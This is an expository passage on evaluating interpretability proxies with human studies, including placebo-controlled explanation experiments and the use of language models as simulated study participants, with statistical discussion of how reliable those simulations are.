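The researchers ran this search with people on two datasets, for ten rounds each. Seven machine learning researchers timed themselves on the census trees and nine on the mushroom trees, giving about 560 and 720 answers respectively. Response times fell over the rounds. The search ended with the fewest nodes and shortest paths for mushrooms, but with the fewest features for the census, although the algorithm had no access to any of these measures. This suggests that the best proxy depends on the dataset.

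The evidence for that is thin, since it comes from one run per dataset, and none of the differences in response time were statistically significant. Practice probably explains little of the improvement, though this rests on one person who took the same quiz ten times and got only about two seconds faster. The trees that the search found were about as quick to use as the best trees by the standard proxies, but the search didn't require anyone to know in advance which proxy to use.

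Simulations on all the datasets support the same point without depending on so few people. Lage and colleagues treated one proxy as the true human score, optimised another, and checked where the truly best model ranked on the optimised proxy. Sometimes it ranked far down the list. Measuring the right quantity on a few cases could work better than measuring the wrong one on a thousand, so a small, noisy human study can be more useful than an exact proxy measurement that tracks the wrong quantity.

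The researchers had hoped to use crowdworkers, but times varied widely between people in a pilot on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The 33 people given one tree took 31.6 seconds on average (standard error 3.0), and the 24 given another took 30.9 seconds (standard error 2.3). With that much variation, detecting a three-second difference would take about 370 people per tree. In the main experiments, the same people saw every tree, so their individual speeds affected all the trees equally. The researchers recommend running such studies with the people who will use the models, who are likely to be more patient and to know the task.

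### A test with placebo explanations

A proxy that works for simulation may fail for another task. An experiment in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) illustrates this. The researchers recruited 796 people on Mechanical Turk. In each of ten trials, a participant saw explanations of two models that predict Airbnb prices and judged which would be more accurate in practice. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The researchers tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was the right answer.

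Each explanation was a bar chart of the 1 to 19 most important features. The importance scores came from one of four sources: a linear model trained with an L2 penalty (*ridge*), a linear model trained with an L1 penalty (*lasso*), SHAP, or a placebo that assigned importance at random. SHAP is a method that divides a complicated model's prediction among its features.

Half the conditions used a "dense" dataset of 19 numeric features, and the other half used a "sparse" dataset with eight more features, six of which were category codes. "Sparse" here describes the data, not the models. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

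| Source of the explanation | Dense data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Random placebo | 49.5 | 60.2 |
| Ridge | 55.1 | 46.7 |
| Lasso | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 |

The placebo results show why a control is necessary. People shown random explanations, which contain no information, were still right 60% of the time on the sparse data. Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants chose the model with the smaller error on the listing shown, which would have been correct for six of the ten listings. Without the placebo, lasso's 54% on the sparse data would have looked slightly better than chance, even though people did better with random explanations.

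Raw percentages also mix differences between explanations with differences between people and listings. The researchers therefore fitted an *item response model*, which psychologists use to separate the ability of a person from the difficulty of a test question:

$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \text{logit}^{-1}\big(\alpha_{\text{person}} + \beta_{\text{item}} + X\theta\big).$$

Here α is the person's ability, β is how easy the listing makes the comparison, and Xθ is the combined effect of the explanation, the number of features, the data and the participant's background. The function logit⁻¹ turns the sum into a probability. Ridge, which the researchers consider the simplest explainer, did best with everything else equal, but on the sparse data it did worst and SHAP did best. The difficulty of the listing varied so much that it mattered more than almost any other factor, which is a good reason to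 test a proxy on many different cases.

The number of features shown had no detectable effect (coefficient 0.02, 95% interval −0.03 to 0.06). If the coefficient is the effect of one extra feature, the interval still allows a substantial effect in either direction, because going from 1 feature to 19 multiplies the coefficient by 18. Someone who would be right half the time with one feature could be right from 37% to 75% of the time with nineteen. The experiment therefore doesn't support sparsity as a proxy for this task. It also doesn't contradict the apartment experiments, because people there guessed a model's output instead of judging its accuracy.

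### Filling in the table of tasks and methods

If the right proxy changes with the task and the data, researchers need something like the table of real tasks and methods that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. Comparing ten methods on ten tasks, with 290 people for each combination, would take 29,000 participants, and many of them would have to be doctors or lawyers.

Matrix factorisation, which many recommendation systems use to predict film ratings, could reduce the number of experiments needed. It describes each task and each method by a few hidden numbers and combines them to predict each cell of the table. With two numbers for each task and method, a ten-by-ten table needs 40 numbers instead of 100, so some cells could stay empty. Someone would still have to work out what the hidden numbers mean and check that interpretation with new experiments. To make the studies easier to run, Doshi-Velez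 and Kim call for shared collections of real problems, linked to paid experts who have agreed to take part. One example is a set of patient records for which the clinician has information that the model lacks.

In *Explanation from Specification*, Naik and Turán (2020) suggest asking users what kind of explanation they need instead of inferring it from a table. A chemist who wants to know why a model classified a molecule a certain way might ask for the part of the molecule responsible, stated in a chemical query language. The algorithm designer then builds an explainer to that specification or shows that it can't be done. This could leave far fewer cells of the table to fill in, but people don't always know what will help them. In the apartment experiments, showing people the model's coefficients seemed an obvious way to help them catch errors, but it made them worse at it.

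Existing studies fill parts of the table. Comparisons of trees with decision tables, rules and formulas fill part of a row for simple classification, although the participants were students and people recruited online. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) brings together five published studies with different purposes, from teaching people to helping them improve a model. But each study compared its own set of explanations, so the rows have few columns in common, and none of the five compared models of different sizes.

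### Language models as simulated participants

Kenny and colleagues collected those studies to see whether language models could fill the cells in place of people. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, had already repeated one study of explanations with seven language models. They reproduced most of its conclusions, though the results depended on the model and on whether it could see its earlier answers. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models to estimate how well concept-based explanations help a user predict a model's output. It presents this as an approximation that can show where a human study would be worthwhile, not as a replacement for one. The language-model scores for autoencoder features use a similar idea.

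Kenny and colleagues gave adapted versions of the five studies to 14 language models. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if a language model ranks the explanations in the same order as people did and −1 if it reverses that order.

| What the study measured | Compared | Average correlation over 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in a recommended film | 6 explanations | 0.76 |
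| Learning to make predictions | 3 explanations | 0.71 |
| Accuracy with an AI system's advice | 3 conditions | 0.67 |
| Improving a model's accuracy | 3 dashboards | 0.57 |
| Willingness to follow a plan after a loan refusal | 200 plans | 0.51 |

The overall average was 0.65, but three of the studies compared only three conditions. Three conditions can be ordered in six ways, and half of those correlate positively with any given order, so a positive result in any one of these studies is weak evidence. The loan figure shows that the language models, like the people in the original study, were less willing to follow plans that required larger changes. It doesn't compare the models with people directly.

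Success on one task also didn't guarantee success on another. Two Claude models reproduced the human order perfectly for accuracy with advice, but their order for improving a model had a correlation of −0.5 with the human one. Taking more samples doesn't fix such errors, because about 100 responses were usually enough to settle a language model's ranking, whether or not it matched the human one.

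The same paper gives a condition under which a ranking survives. Suppose a language model overestimates people's scores by $\epsilon_i$ for explanation i and by $\epsilon_j$ for explanation j. It will still order the two correctly if

$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|,$$

where μ is the average human score. If people get 80% right with a four-leaf tree and 70% with an eight-leaf tree, while a language model gets 98% and 97%, the errors are 18 and 27 points. They differ by 9 points, less than the human gap of 10, so the order survives, but only just. Kenny and colleagues expect the most reliable rankings when explanations differ in kind and people respond to them very differently. Comparing two sizes of tree is nearly the opposite case. A language model may also find both trees trivial, and its response time says nothing about a loan officer's.

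Results from psychology are less encouraging. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, ran ten language models through 12 classic experiments on people, with several ways of describing the participant to the model. On a measure of agreement about the size of effects, the best combination of model and description scored 0.27, while a perfect repetition with people would score about 0.93. The models produced effects of roughly the right size overall, but didn't reproduce which were large and which were small, which is what a researcher needs to know when choosing between designs. Most were small or inexpensive, so stronger models might do better, although size didn't predict agreement within the group. In a smaller comparison, Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, found that GPT-4o, by then an old model, did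 not accurately simulate 30 people.

False positives are a particular danger when language models replace human participants in validating a proxy. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication of 156 studies in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If a single language model had both rates, it would be about as likely to produce a significant result whether or not the proxy matters to people, so the result would be no evidence that it does.

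Hullman and colleagues see more promise in combining simulated answers with human ones. One method estimates the human average as

$$\bar{Y} - \lambda\,(\bar{S}_{\text{same}} - \bar{S}_{\text{extra}}).$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the average of the human answers, $\bar{S}_{\text{same}}$ is the average of simulated answers for the same people and questions, and $\bar{S}_{\text{extra}}$ is the average for a much larger simulated sample. Suppose 100 officers get 70% right, their simulated counterparts get 85%, and another 10,000 simulated officers get 83%. The first sample was apparently a little easier than usual, so with λ = 1 the estimate falls to 68%. The language model's general overconfidence cancels out because it raises both simulated averages. If the model's answers are useless, the best λ is zero and the estimate uses only the human data.

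So far, simulated participants have only slightly reduced the number of people a study needs. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions made 10,000 human decisions as informative as 11,275 at most. In two social surveys, the gain was up to 14%. With a gain of about 13%, the lender would need 257 officers per group instead of 290. Simulated participants may help more before the study begins, when researchers can use them to find ambiguous questions or instructions that don't explain how to read a tree.
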